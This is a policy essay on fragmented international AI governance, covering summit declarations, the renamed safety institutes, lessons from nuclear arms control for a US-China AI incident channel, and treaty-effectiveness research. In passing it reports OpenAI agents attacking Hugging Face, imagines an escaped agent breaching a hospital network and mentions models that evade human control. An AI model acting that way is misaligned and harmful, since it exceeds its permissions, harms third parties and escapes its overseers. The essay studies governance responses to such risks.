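The Seoul summit produced the most specific text, in which ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the level at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. China sent a representative to the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

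The Paris statement, issued nine months later, contained no thresholds. Its signatories praised the earlier summits and turned to digital divides, jobs and energy use. No government announced that it had abandoned the plan to set them. Companies had promised in Seoul to set their own thresholds, so the decision about how much risk is acceptable stayed largely with them.

The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Its section on secure AI recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and describes a voluntary, shared collection of testing tools. Iran and Israel both endorsed the declaration, as did Russia and Ukraine, and agreement was easier because the text required so little of them.

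The growing number of signatories doesn't by itself explain this loss of content. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries described the dangers in more detail than the leaders of ten countries and the EU had the day before. By the Paris summit, the United States had a new president, and France, like India later, wanted summits about the benefits of AI and access to it, a reasonable aim for countries that import most of the technology. Because both changes came at once, we can't tell from the record which mattered more.

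Nineteen countries and the EU are on the published lists for all four texts, counting New Zealand, which joined the Bletchley declaration a year late. Neither the United States nor China is among them. The Bletchley declaration is the only one of the four in which both countries acknowledged catastrophic risk.

### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris

The United States declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, so the best evidence of them is what its officials said elsewhere. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not "AI safety" (GZERO Media, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). He added that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*).

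But the Paris statement had little about safety for him to reject. It supported new UN bodies, sustainable development and gender equality. In New Delhi a year later, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, objected to similar things. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he criticised "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" and said the UN's Global Dialogue had an atmosphere of fear. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said.

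The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration after refusing to sign the one in Paris, a contrast that Brookings called noteworthy. The New Delhi text mentions neither the UN's new bodies nor gender equality, and it promises to respect national sovereignty. The administration therefore most likely refused in Paris because of the UN commitments and the social goals, though this is inferred from the differences between the two texts and no official has confirmed it.

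Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from the House of Lords, wrote that Britain had not signed the Paris text because it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. This stated complaint was nearly the opposite of Vance's. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to see what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

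The complaint about security had some basis, because the Bletchley declaration had warned of dangers from cyberattacks and biotechnology and the Paris statement did not. According to a note in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), the Paris statement covers only civil uses of AI, but earlier summits had the same limit. The limit also doesn't explain the omission because a terrorist can misuse a civilian chatbot.

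Britain's signature in New Delhi is harder to reconcile with its explanation for refusing to sign in Paris. The New Delhi text contains less about global governance than the Paris one and only general remarks on security, so vagueness would have been a stronger reason to refuse it. Britain made the same choice as the United States in both 2025 and 2026, during a period when ministers were also delaying their AI bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. Two matching decisions don't prove that Britain followed Washington, since ministers may have concluded that refusing had achieved nothing.

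### The safety institutes

At Bletchley, ten countries and the EU met ten companies to discuss testing models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not among them. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul and agreed to build a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies whose technical staff evaluate models. The UK government said at the time that Britain had founded the first institute and that the United States, Japan and Singapore had followed.

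The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Commission as members. Canada's innovation department (ISED) published the network's founding statement in *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

In 2025 the British and American institutes and the international network all dropped "safety" from their names. In February, three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would no longer work on bias. In June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to test models for threats to national security, make voluntary agreements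 with developers and resist foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome for American companies. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

A change of name is poor evidence that the work has weakened. Both national agendas still included cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are among the dangers that matter most for catastrophic risk. The network's founding statement had already described its members as "technical organisations", so "measurement" fairly describes their joint task. The American instruction to resist foreign rules is a more serious change because it requires one member to oppose policies that another member's findings might support.

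The network's members continued to work together. They renamed it after talks in San Diego, where Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States remained a member, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) reported. The network later met in Seoul and issued a document on best practice, which the AI Security Institute describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

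Common testing methods matter because an institute's results can depend on how many attempts it gives a model. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task each time it tries. An institute that allows one attempt has a 5% chance of seeing it succeed, while one that allows 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.95^20). Without an agreed procedure, two governments could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions about whether to worry.

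The network has agreed on how to measure models, but its members have no guarantee of access to the models, and the methods are useless without it. Britain coordinated the network and the United States belonged to it, but this did not protect British access when the Trump administration blocked foreign testing in 2026.

### The other forums

| Forum | Who takes part | Aim | Overlap or conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
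| UN scientific panel | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | Summarise evidence about AI | Overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Bletchley |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Discuss AI governance | The United States rejects it |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Seven rich democracies and the EU | A voluntary code of conduct for developers | The OECD collects companies' reports on the code |
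| OECD | 38 mostly wealthy countries | Shared principles, data and policy advice | Includes every G7 country, but not China or India |
| Council of Europe convention | States that join, in Europe and beyond | A binding duty to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when using AI | Countries may exempt national security |
| China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization | Open to all, with headquarters planned for Shanghai | Cooperation on AI development and rules | Competes with American offers and with the UN |

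The G7 and the OECD divide their work sensibly. The G7 governments wrote the code, and the OECD, which has a permanent staff, gathers the evidence. Many forums also endorse one another. Digital Watch's longer list of Paris signatories includes the UN, UNESCO, the OECD and the Council of Europe, so some of the summits' supposed rivals signed a summit's text.

The sharper conflict is between the United States and China over developing countries. China proposed its new organisation in July 2025 and presents it as open to everyone. In New Delhi, Kratsios offered financing for American AI exports, volunteers to help install the technology, and an initiative on standards for AI agents. He argued that countries should build "sovereign" AI on American components and that focusing on speculative risks shuts poorer countries out of the AI economy. His concern about exclusion is legitimate, but relying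 on American technology is also risky. In June 2026, Washington barred foreign users from Anthropic's Fable 5. A government competing for customers also has little reason to demand safety tests that its rival doesn't require.

### One institution or many?

In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" for a set of partly overlapping institutions on one subject, with none in charge of the others. They studied the genetic material in crops and wild plants. Countries whose companies bred new varieties sought property rights in trade talks, while countries rich in wild plants claimed sovereignty over them in biodiversity talks. Choosing the forum most likely to give the desired result is called *forum shopping*.

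Robert Keohane and Victor were more hopeful in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). They argued that when countries' interests differ widely, several loosely linked institutions can adapt better than one comprehensive treaty. Some can move ahead while others are stuck, as long as their rules don't conflict too much.

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp applied the debate to AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They argued that a central body would have more political power and waste less effort, but could be slow, adapt badly, and struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership. They thought a badly designed central body might be worse than fragmentation.

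AI offers clear examples of forum shopping. The United States rejects the UN's dialogue and prefers bilateral deals, in which it has more leverage. China supports the UN, where developing countries have most of the votes, and proposes an organisation on its own territory. The two also hold separate talks with each other. But states shop for forums mainly to escape or obtain rules, and no forum in the table except the Council of Europe was close to imposing any. So far the greater harm may be delay. Twycross wrote that Britain's promised legislation "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security". There is no such approach while the major powers disagree about where to discuss AI, and a government can keep citing its absence to put off legislation.

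Forum shopping can also help supporters of strict rules, as it did when they took the blocked Arms Trade Treaty to the UN General Assembly. A country that wants thresholds for dangerous models could try taking the Seoul plan there too, though none has.

Duplicated effort is easier to find. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report both summarise research on AI's dangers, although the Paris signatories asked for efforts that avoid duplication. A second assessment has some value because governments that distrust a report that began at a British summit may accept one from experts the General Assembly chose. But duplication burdens small countries most. If preparing for one forum takes two specialists, a ministry with four specialists can follow two of the six forums in the table, while one with 12 can follow them all. Fragmentation therefore favours the governments that already have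 the most influence.

The case for many forums depends mostly on resilience. Suppose one central body would have a 50% chance of producing a useful agreement, and four smaller forums would each have a 20% chance. If the four succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59%, which is higher than the central body's. But forums, like national safeguards, can share a cause of failure. If a great power blocked agreement everywhere half the time, and each forum had a 40% chance the rest of the time, the chance of at least one success would fall to 44%. The calculation also overstates the value of the smaller forums, because it treats an agreement among a few countries as equal to one that covers everyone.

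The record fits the second case better. The change of government in Washington affected the summits, the American institute and the UN dialogue together. The work that survived was technical advice, which a government can ignore. The institutes went on developing tests after the summits moved away from catastrophic risk, and in September 2026 the UN's scientific panel took up the danger of losing control of AI after the Hugging Face hack. No other forum took over the Seoul ministers' plan to agree on thresholds, the part of the summits' work that could have limited what companies build.

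A central body founded at Bletchley might not have done better. The Trump administration could have left it, as it has left several other international organisations, or stayed and changed its purpose. The institutes' network dropped "safety" from its name within 13 months, with its members' agreement. A treaty with fixed duties and a notice period would at least have forced a government to announce its withdrawal, whereas the plan for thresholds lapsed without anyone having to explain why.

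## Arms control and US–China AI talks during geopolitical crises

A treaty with fixed duties is harder to abandon quietly than a summit declaration, but a crisis can still stop it. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their nuclear weapons by agreement for more than 50 years, until the last limits lapsed in February 2026. Seven months later, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. The history of nuclear arms control is the best available evidence on whether that channel would work when relations are at their worst.

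### Three nuclear treaties

President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers. That December Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. Carter then asked the Senate, which must approve treaties, to postpone its debate, and it never voted on SALT II.

Although the invasion stopped ratification, each government said it would respect the treaty as long as the other did, and they broadly kept to its limits until President Reagan abandoned it in 1986. The invasion may get too much of the blame for the treaty not being ratified, because days earlier the Senate Armed Services Committee had declared the treaty contrary to national security.

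The 1987 INF treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014, months after Russia annexed Crimea, the United States publicly accused it of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. With no inspectors to settle the matter, the two governments argued for five years. Russia displayed a missile in January 2019, but American officials replied that nobody could judge a missile's range by looking at it. The United States withdrew that August, also objecting that China had many such missiles and had never joined the treaty. The only remaining limit was Russia's promise not to deploy these missiles first, which it dropped in August 2025.

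New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It broke down in stages. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, and data exchanges also stopped. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both sides said they still kept to the limits.

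New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, but President Trump called the treaty a bad deal and wanted a new one that included China, whose arsenal had grown from 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. China refused, and Russia argued that Britain and France should then count as well. Each demand is reasonable on its own, but, as in Geneva, adding participants gives more governments the power to block an agreement.

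Talks on a replacement for New START made no progress for months. On the day the treaty expired, the American and Russian armed forces agreed to restore a high-level dialogue suspended in 2021. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After the six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the two countries had no dialogue on the subject. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, reports that the Kremlin's spokesman said in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday".

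In November Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, held their first three-way meeting, in Shenzhen. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *APEC Summit* (2026) that they pledged to discuss reducing nuclear risks, but this pledge does not restore the limits or the inspections.

### How China and the United States stopped talking

China has never accepted limits on its nuclear arsenal, so a crisis with the United States mostly interrupts talks.

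| Channel | When it stopped | Why | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence policy talks | August 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan | January 2024 |
| Maritime safety talks between the armed forces | August 2022 | Same visit | April 2024 |
| Calls between regional commanders | August 2022 | Same visit | September 2024 |
| Nuclear arms control talks | July 2024 | American arms sales to Taiwan | Leaders pledged in November 2026 to discuss nuclear risks |
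| AI dialogue | After one meeting, in May 2024 | Neither side announced a break | September 2026, in a new form |

The gap in military contacts soon mattered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, at a time when the two militaries needed a working channel more than usual.

The United States and China held their only AI dialogue under President Biden in Geneva. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two governments did agree six months later that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

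The Trump administration restarted the AI talks as part of its trade talks with China. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue under this arrangement in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the dialogue.

Days later Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and create a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China wrote "AI". According to the Greek news site InfoCom, the White House did not give a starting date, say which incidents would justify using the channel, or specify what each side would share.

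Bessent later said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported that they had set the next round for 27 November. It is unclear whether that meeting took place.

According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement.

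Military contacts have held up better this time. The United States tightened its chip rules on 16 November, and two days later officers from both countries began a three-day meeting in Shanghai on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. A working group on crisis communications had met in Washington earlier that month. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), a memorandum on preventing accidents remains unfinished, partly because American officials disagree about it. New chip rules are a much milder test than the crisis over Taiwan that closed these channels in 2022.

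### Why crises stop cooperation

Suspending talks is an easy way to punish a rival. It does less damage at home than a trade embargo, and a government can offer to resume the talks in return for something else. It works best when the rival values the talks more than the government suspending them does. Suppose a year of military talks is worth 2 to China and 6 to the United States. China then gains by suspending them if it values the pressure on Washington, or the signal to its own public, at more than 2. If the talks were also worth 6 to China, it would have to value the pressure or the signal at more than 6.

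Military safety talks between China and the United States are probably this lopsided. The two militaries' encounters mostly happen near China's coast, and Chinese officials have compared safety rules to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. American officials also make suspending the talks more tempting for China when they say in public how badly they need them.

Leaders also fear punishment at home. A senator who voted for SALT II in 1980 could expect an opponent to accuse him of rewarding an invasion, whether or not the treaty made Americans safer. The AI channel needs no Senate vote, so a crisis can't block its ratification. But a later president could abandon it alone, and it would have few defenders in Congress. Trump has shown little interest in going further. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the Washington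 summit he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is".

When inspections stop, each side also loses its best means of catching cheating. New START allowed up to ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. If Russia had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one, and twenty checks over two years would have had an 88% chance. Satellites can count silos and submarines, but they can't see how many warheads a missile carries.

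When military planners lack information, they prepare for the worst case. Suppose two sides start with 1,550 warheads each and take turns building up to the highest number the other might have. If inspections keep each estimate within 2%, the larger arsenal after five turns is about 1,710. If estimates can be wrong by 20%, it is about 3,860, even though each side wanted only to match the other.

Real arsenals grow more slowly because warheads need factories, money and missiles to carry them. A government may also decide it has enough to deter an attack, whatever the other side's total. But the example shows why the claim that both sides kept to the limits was less reassuring in 2025 than in 2019, when inspectors could still check it.

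These mechanisms can combine. Russia suspended its participation to punish Western support for Ukraine, and this also ended verification. American officials then had less reason to trust Russia's figures and could more easily argue against extending the limits. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, gave other reasons for letting the treaty expire, namely that it did not include China or cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. But those gaps had existed since 2010, when China's arsenal was much smaller and relations with Russia were better.

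### Agreements that came out of a crisis or survived one

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to cooperation within a year. During the crisis, letters between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev could take half a day to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

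The test ban left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviets offered no more than three. Both countries went on testing underground for decades. But other countries could detect most violations of the narrower ban from the fallout, so the treaty didn't need inspections, which a later crisis could have stopped.

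The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 required American and Soviet warships to keep clear of each other and not to simulate attacks. Naval officers negotiated it and met regularly to review incidents. They kept meeting even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended SALT II's chances in the Senate.

An even closer comparison comes from 2023, when Russia suspended New START but said it would keep notifying the United States of its long-range missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Both decisions involved the same countries and came in the same month of the same war, so the difference probably lies in the agreements. A launch notice protects the country that sends it, because it stops the other side from mistaking a test for an attack, while admitting inspectors mainly reassures the other side.

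Low visibility seems to protect talks less than people often suppose. American and Chinese officers have held maritime safety talks since 1998 under a little-known agreement, but China still cancelled them in 2022, while the famous Washington–Moscow hotline has lasted more than 60 years. A technical remit doesn't explain the difference either, because the American talks with China and with the Soviet Union dealt with much the same problem. The Soviet and American navies sailed the same oceans and ran similar risks, so both sides had as much to lose from ending their talks, whereas China doesn't think it has as much to lose as the United States.

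What the crisis is about also matters. Kennedy and Khrushchev came close to nuclear war in 1962, and the hotline and the test ban dealt with parts of that danger. The invasion of Afghanistan had nothing to do with counting missiles, so SALT II could not help with the crisis, and delaying it could serve as punishment. The balloon incident is a partial exception, since military talks could have helped with it but didn't resume for almost a year. China had suspended them over Taiwan, and that dispute remained.

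These conclusions rest on a handful of cases, and historians may remember the agreements that survived because survival was unusual. The Incidents at Sea agreement also survived partly through luck, because the two navies never had a collision serious enough to make their governments abandon it.

### What carries over to AI

An AI incident warning resembles a missile launch notice more than an inspection. If an American company's agent escapes and breaks into a Chinese hospital's network, the US government benefits from saying quickly that it was an accident. The channel is therefore more likely to survive a crisis than a treaty limiting the size of models. The Hugging Face hack was also a crisis about the danger the channel addresses, though nobody has shown that it caused Trump and Xi to agree.

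However, a government knows when it launches a missile, whereas OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The US government couldn't have warned anyone before the company knew. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. California's SB 53 requires companies to report some incidents to the state, but no national law requires them to report all serious ones to the federal government.

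A warning is more informative when companies make these reports quickly. Suppose Chinese officials think an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. Washington sends a warning after 80% of accidents, and a false one after 20% of attacks. A warning raises the officials' estimate of the probability that the intrusion was an accident to 80%, and silence lowers it to 20%. If companies report so slowly that Washington can warn after only 40% of accidents, a warning raises the estimate to 67% and silence lowers it to 43%.

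The better a channel works, the more alarming silence on it becomes. This is useful in ordinary times, but dangerous if one side has stopped using the channel without the other knowing. If either government suspends the channel, it should announce this clearly so that nobody mistakes its silence for an admission of guilt.

Counting is also much harder for AI than for missiles. A warhead stays in one place until someone moves it, but a company can copy a model's weights onto other computers, and new tools or further training can make the same model more dangerous. Satellites can find large data centres but can't show what runs inside them. Governments could count chips or inspect the biggest training runs, but a limit based on either would depend on inspectors, as New START did. The test ban suggests starting with what outsiders can already observe, even if that leaves out something important.

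Outsiders can't verify compliance with the military agreement in Shenzhen because they can't tell whether a person really decided to launch an operation or merely pressed a button when a computer recommended it. If each army suspects the other of letting machines decide faster, each has a reason to plan for the worst and do the same. The agreement might still help officers who want to resist this, since they can cite their own president, but a rival government can't rely on that.

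Sharing test methods looks more promising because neither side has to trust the other. In December 1962 a Pentagon official publicly described the locks that stop people from firing American nuclear weapons without authorisation, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to install its own. The United States gained from safer Soviet weapons even if Soviet leaders remained hostile. Better Chinese tests for models that evade human control would benefit Americans in the same way. But both governments would have good reason to withhold tests that reveal how to make a model more dangerous, such as one that lists in detail the steps in building a biological weapon.

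The structure of the AI dialogue is less promising. Holding it within the trade talks gives it powerful sponsors and may have helped it survive the new chip restrictions. But the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the finance officials who lead the dialogue would also conduct any new tariff war. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear. If he is right, it is even more important to protect the incident channel from other disputes.

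Constant use would help protect the channel. Operators have sent test messages over the nuclear hotline every hour since 1963, so they can tell if it fails. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly argue that the United States and China should develop a habit of talking before they need it. A weekly exchange of reports on minor incidents between technical staff, whom Triolo also recommends involving, would get both sides used to the format and reveal disagreements about what counts as serious. It would also make a suspension visible within days.

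Companies and security teams could also warn one another without waiting for their governments. Computer security specialists have done this across borders for decades through FIRST, an international body. But in 2019 FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei because of American export controls, so even a technical network can lose members in a political dispute. The US Commerce Department, which runs the controls, could make another suspension less likely by exempting safety warnings from them.

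## How often collective regimes fail, and whether acting alone would do better

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 outlasted the failure of SALT II, but far more people have heard of SALT II. Failures make news, and researchers then study them, so well-known cases are a poor guide to how often collective efforts fail.

Suppose governments make 100 agreements and 30 fail. Someone who studies only ten of the failures can learn how agreements break down but not how often, because the same ten could have been collected if 90 had failed. Studying only failures can also mislead about causes. If eight of the ten had a consensus rule, consensus would look dangerous even if 56 of the 70 lasting agreements, the same proportion, had one too.

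Failures can also be undercounted, since a company that quietly ignores its safety policy counts as a success until somebody checks. A fair estimate needs a list of agreements chosen without knowing how each turned out. Nobody has such a list for AI agreements, which are few and recent, so the nearest substitute is research on treaties.

### What studies of treaties have found

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues tried to combine every study that had measured a treaty's effects in numbers. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that his team worked on it for ten years and went through 24,096 records to find 224 such studies. According to Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, only about 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties. The team considered only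 treaties with more than two members, so SALT II and New START could not have qualified.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. Trade rules did well even on social questions, with studies linking the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), to lower rates of child labour.

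The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results. Studies linked it to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit because they face few consequences for breaking them. If so, these states are decoupling their formal commitments from their practice. But the convention is unusually hard to evaluate, because every UN member except the United States has ratified it. Researchers therefore have to compare early joiners with late ones, and whatever led a government to join early may also have affected child labour.

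The claim that treaties have "mostly failed" is stronger than the evidence supports. A study that finds no measurable effect may have had too little data to detect one. The 53 treaties studied are also a small, non-random sample of the more than 250,000 in existence, because researchers tend to study treaties that are famous or have good statistics.

The method may also overstate how well trade treaties work compared with other treaties. To compare outcomes as different as exports and torture, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which is a measure of uncertainty. A Z-statistic therefore grows with the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Trade researchers can compare pairs of countries, and 190 countries make 17,955 pairs, while torture researchers have only the 190 countries. If two treaties had equally large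 effects and every pair counted as independent evidence, the trade treaty's Z-statistic would be nearly ten times as large. Pairs that share a country aren't independent, so the real advantage is smaller, but it could explain part of the gap between trade treaties and the others.

Environmental treaties showed no effect on average, but the Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Zaelke (2026) argues in *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice* that the protocol and its 2016 amendment show that quick, effective action is possible on some climate-warming pollutants.

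Counting withdrawals would give a different failure rate. Governments have to announce withdrawals, which makes them easy to count, but they are a poor measure of failure. The mine treaty still binds most of the world's countries, even though Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left it. Russia did more damage to New START by suspending its participation without formally withdrawing. A government that joined a human rights treaty for show has no reason to leave, so few withdrawals may only mean that a treaty requires little of its members.

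### What helps agreements last

Hoffman's team compared enforcement, complaint procedures, oversight and transparency in treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed to make the treaties more effective. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties in these areas are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

That would be bad news for most of what governments have agreed on AI. But countries accept penalties more readily when they already intend to comply, so enforcement may be more a sign of commitment than a cause of it. The team also found larger effects when studies measured them from a treaty's signing than from its entry into force, when penalties usually become available. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiating and signing can themselves change what governments do, but governments may equally have signed what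 they had already decided to do.

Trade agreements have built-in enforcement. According to *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, WTO members exchange concessions, and one member can bring a claim against another that breaks its commitments. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange, so they rely on reports and complaints.

An AI safety agreement would fall between the two. Each country would care a great deal whether the others complied, but couldn't sensibly retaliate in kind. Answering a tariff with a tariff hurts the offender, but answering a dangerous training run with another would add to the danger for everyone, including the country retaliating. The penalty would have to be something else, such as losing access to chips or markets.

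Verification matters for the same reason. All states have an interest in each state's compliance with a disarmament treaty, so such treaties depend on independent inspection. The review's poor result for oversight is consistent with this, since much treaty oversight consists of governments reporting on themselves. According to *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, critics routinely question countries' public health self-assessments because the assessments are easy to manipulate. Outside evaluations are voluntary, and the article recommends combining self-reporting with independent review.

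Purely voluntary codes can have even less effect. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* examines a World Health Organization code on hiring health workers from abroad. Both 11 months and four years after the code was adopted, most interviewees in four rich countries reported that it had led to no significant change in policy.

An escape clause can help a rule survive. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a crisis makes a government unwilling to keep a rule. If its only choice is to leave for good, the rule has about a 35% chance of lasting ten years. If the government may instead suspend the rule for a year, and returns seven times out of ten, the yearly chance of losing the rule permanently falls to 3%, and its chance of lasting ten years rises to about 74%. World trade rules similarly let a member temporarily protect an industry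 from a surge of imports.

For AI, the year in which a party suspends its obligations under an escape clause might be the dangerous one. Escape clauses would therefore suit reporting duties better than a ban on the riskiest training. A clause that lets a developer relax a safeguard in response to competitors is also a kind of escape clause, and it would be safer if it set a date for restoring the safeguard.

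Agreements also need a way to grow stronger. Under the WHO's tobacco treaty, governments can add obligations through separate protocols, but the first of these, on illicit trade, took from 2012 to 2018 to come into force, as *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes. The Montreal Protocol is faster because its members can speed up the phase-out of chemicals it already covers without new ratification. If they can't reach consensus, a qualified majority can make the change, which then binds all members. Regular reviews also help. Selin and Selin (2026) note in *How to evaluate a global environmental agreement* that many environmental treaties provide for members to evaluate how well they work, partly to keep them on course.

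The Montreal Protocol also restricts trade in the chemicals it controls with countries that haven't joined, so a government that refuses to join loses some of that trade. An AI agreement could do the same with advanced chips if the few countries able to make them agreed.

### What 272 experts expected

The broadest evidence on AI itself is expert opinion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous reasoning. One risk was governance failure, which they defined as "inadequate regulatory frameworks and oversight mechanisms that fail to keep pace with AI development", leaving society unable to manage AI's dangers.

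Of the 272, 155 claimed expertise on governance failure, and the survey asked people to rate the severity only of risks they claimed to know about. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by September 2030:

- negligible, with at most minor injuries or losses under $10,000
- minor, with serious injuries but no deaths
- substantial, with 1 to 99 deaths or losses of $1 million to $100 million
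- severe, with up to a million deaths or losses of $100 million to $10 billion
- catastrophic, with more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or a comparable harm such as the global collapse of democracy.

They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations took no further measures specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm.

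| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 16.6% | 7% |
| Governance failure | About 14% | Between 5% and 10% |

Experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. One estimated a 40% chance that governance failure would cause one under business as usual, nearly three times the average.

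The 14% comes from experts judging how much harm inadequate regulation would do. Their business-as-usual scenario already assumes that governments add nothing, so the figure doesn't measure how often governance fails. It also doesn't forecast extinction, since $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output. Saeri and colleagues warn that their panel consisted of risk specialists, some of them volunteers, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than proven forecasters do.

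The difference between the scenarios is more informative, because the same people answered both questions on the same scale. They expected modest measures to more than halve the danger from racing, which does much to undermine collective agreements. But Saeri and colleagues described those measures only briefly, so each expert may have imagined a different policy, and nobody estimated how likely governments were to adopt such measures. One expert suggested that developers could jointly own an insurance company, set minimum standards through it and police one another. If the company insured only developers that met the standards, insurance would be another benefit limited to members.

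### The argument for a pivotal act

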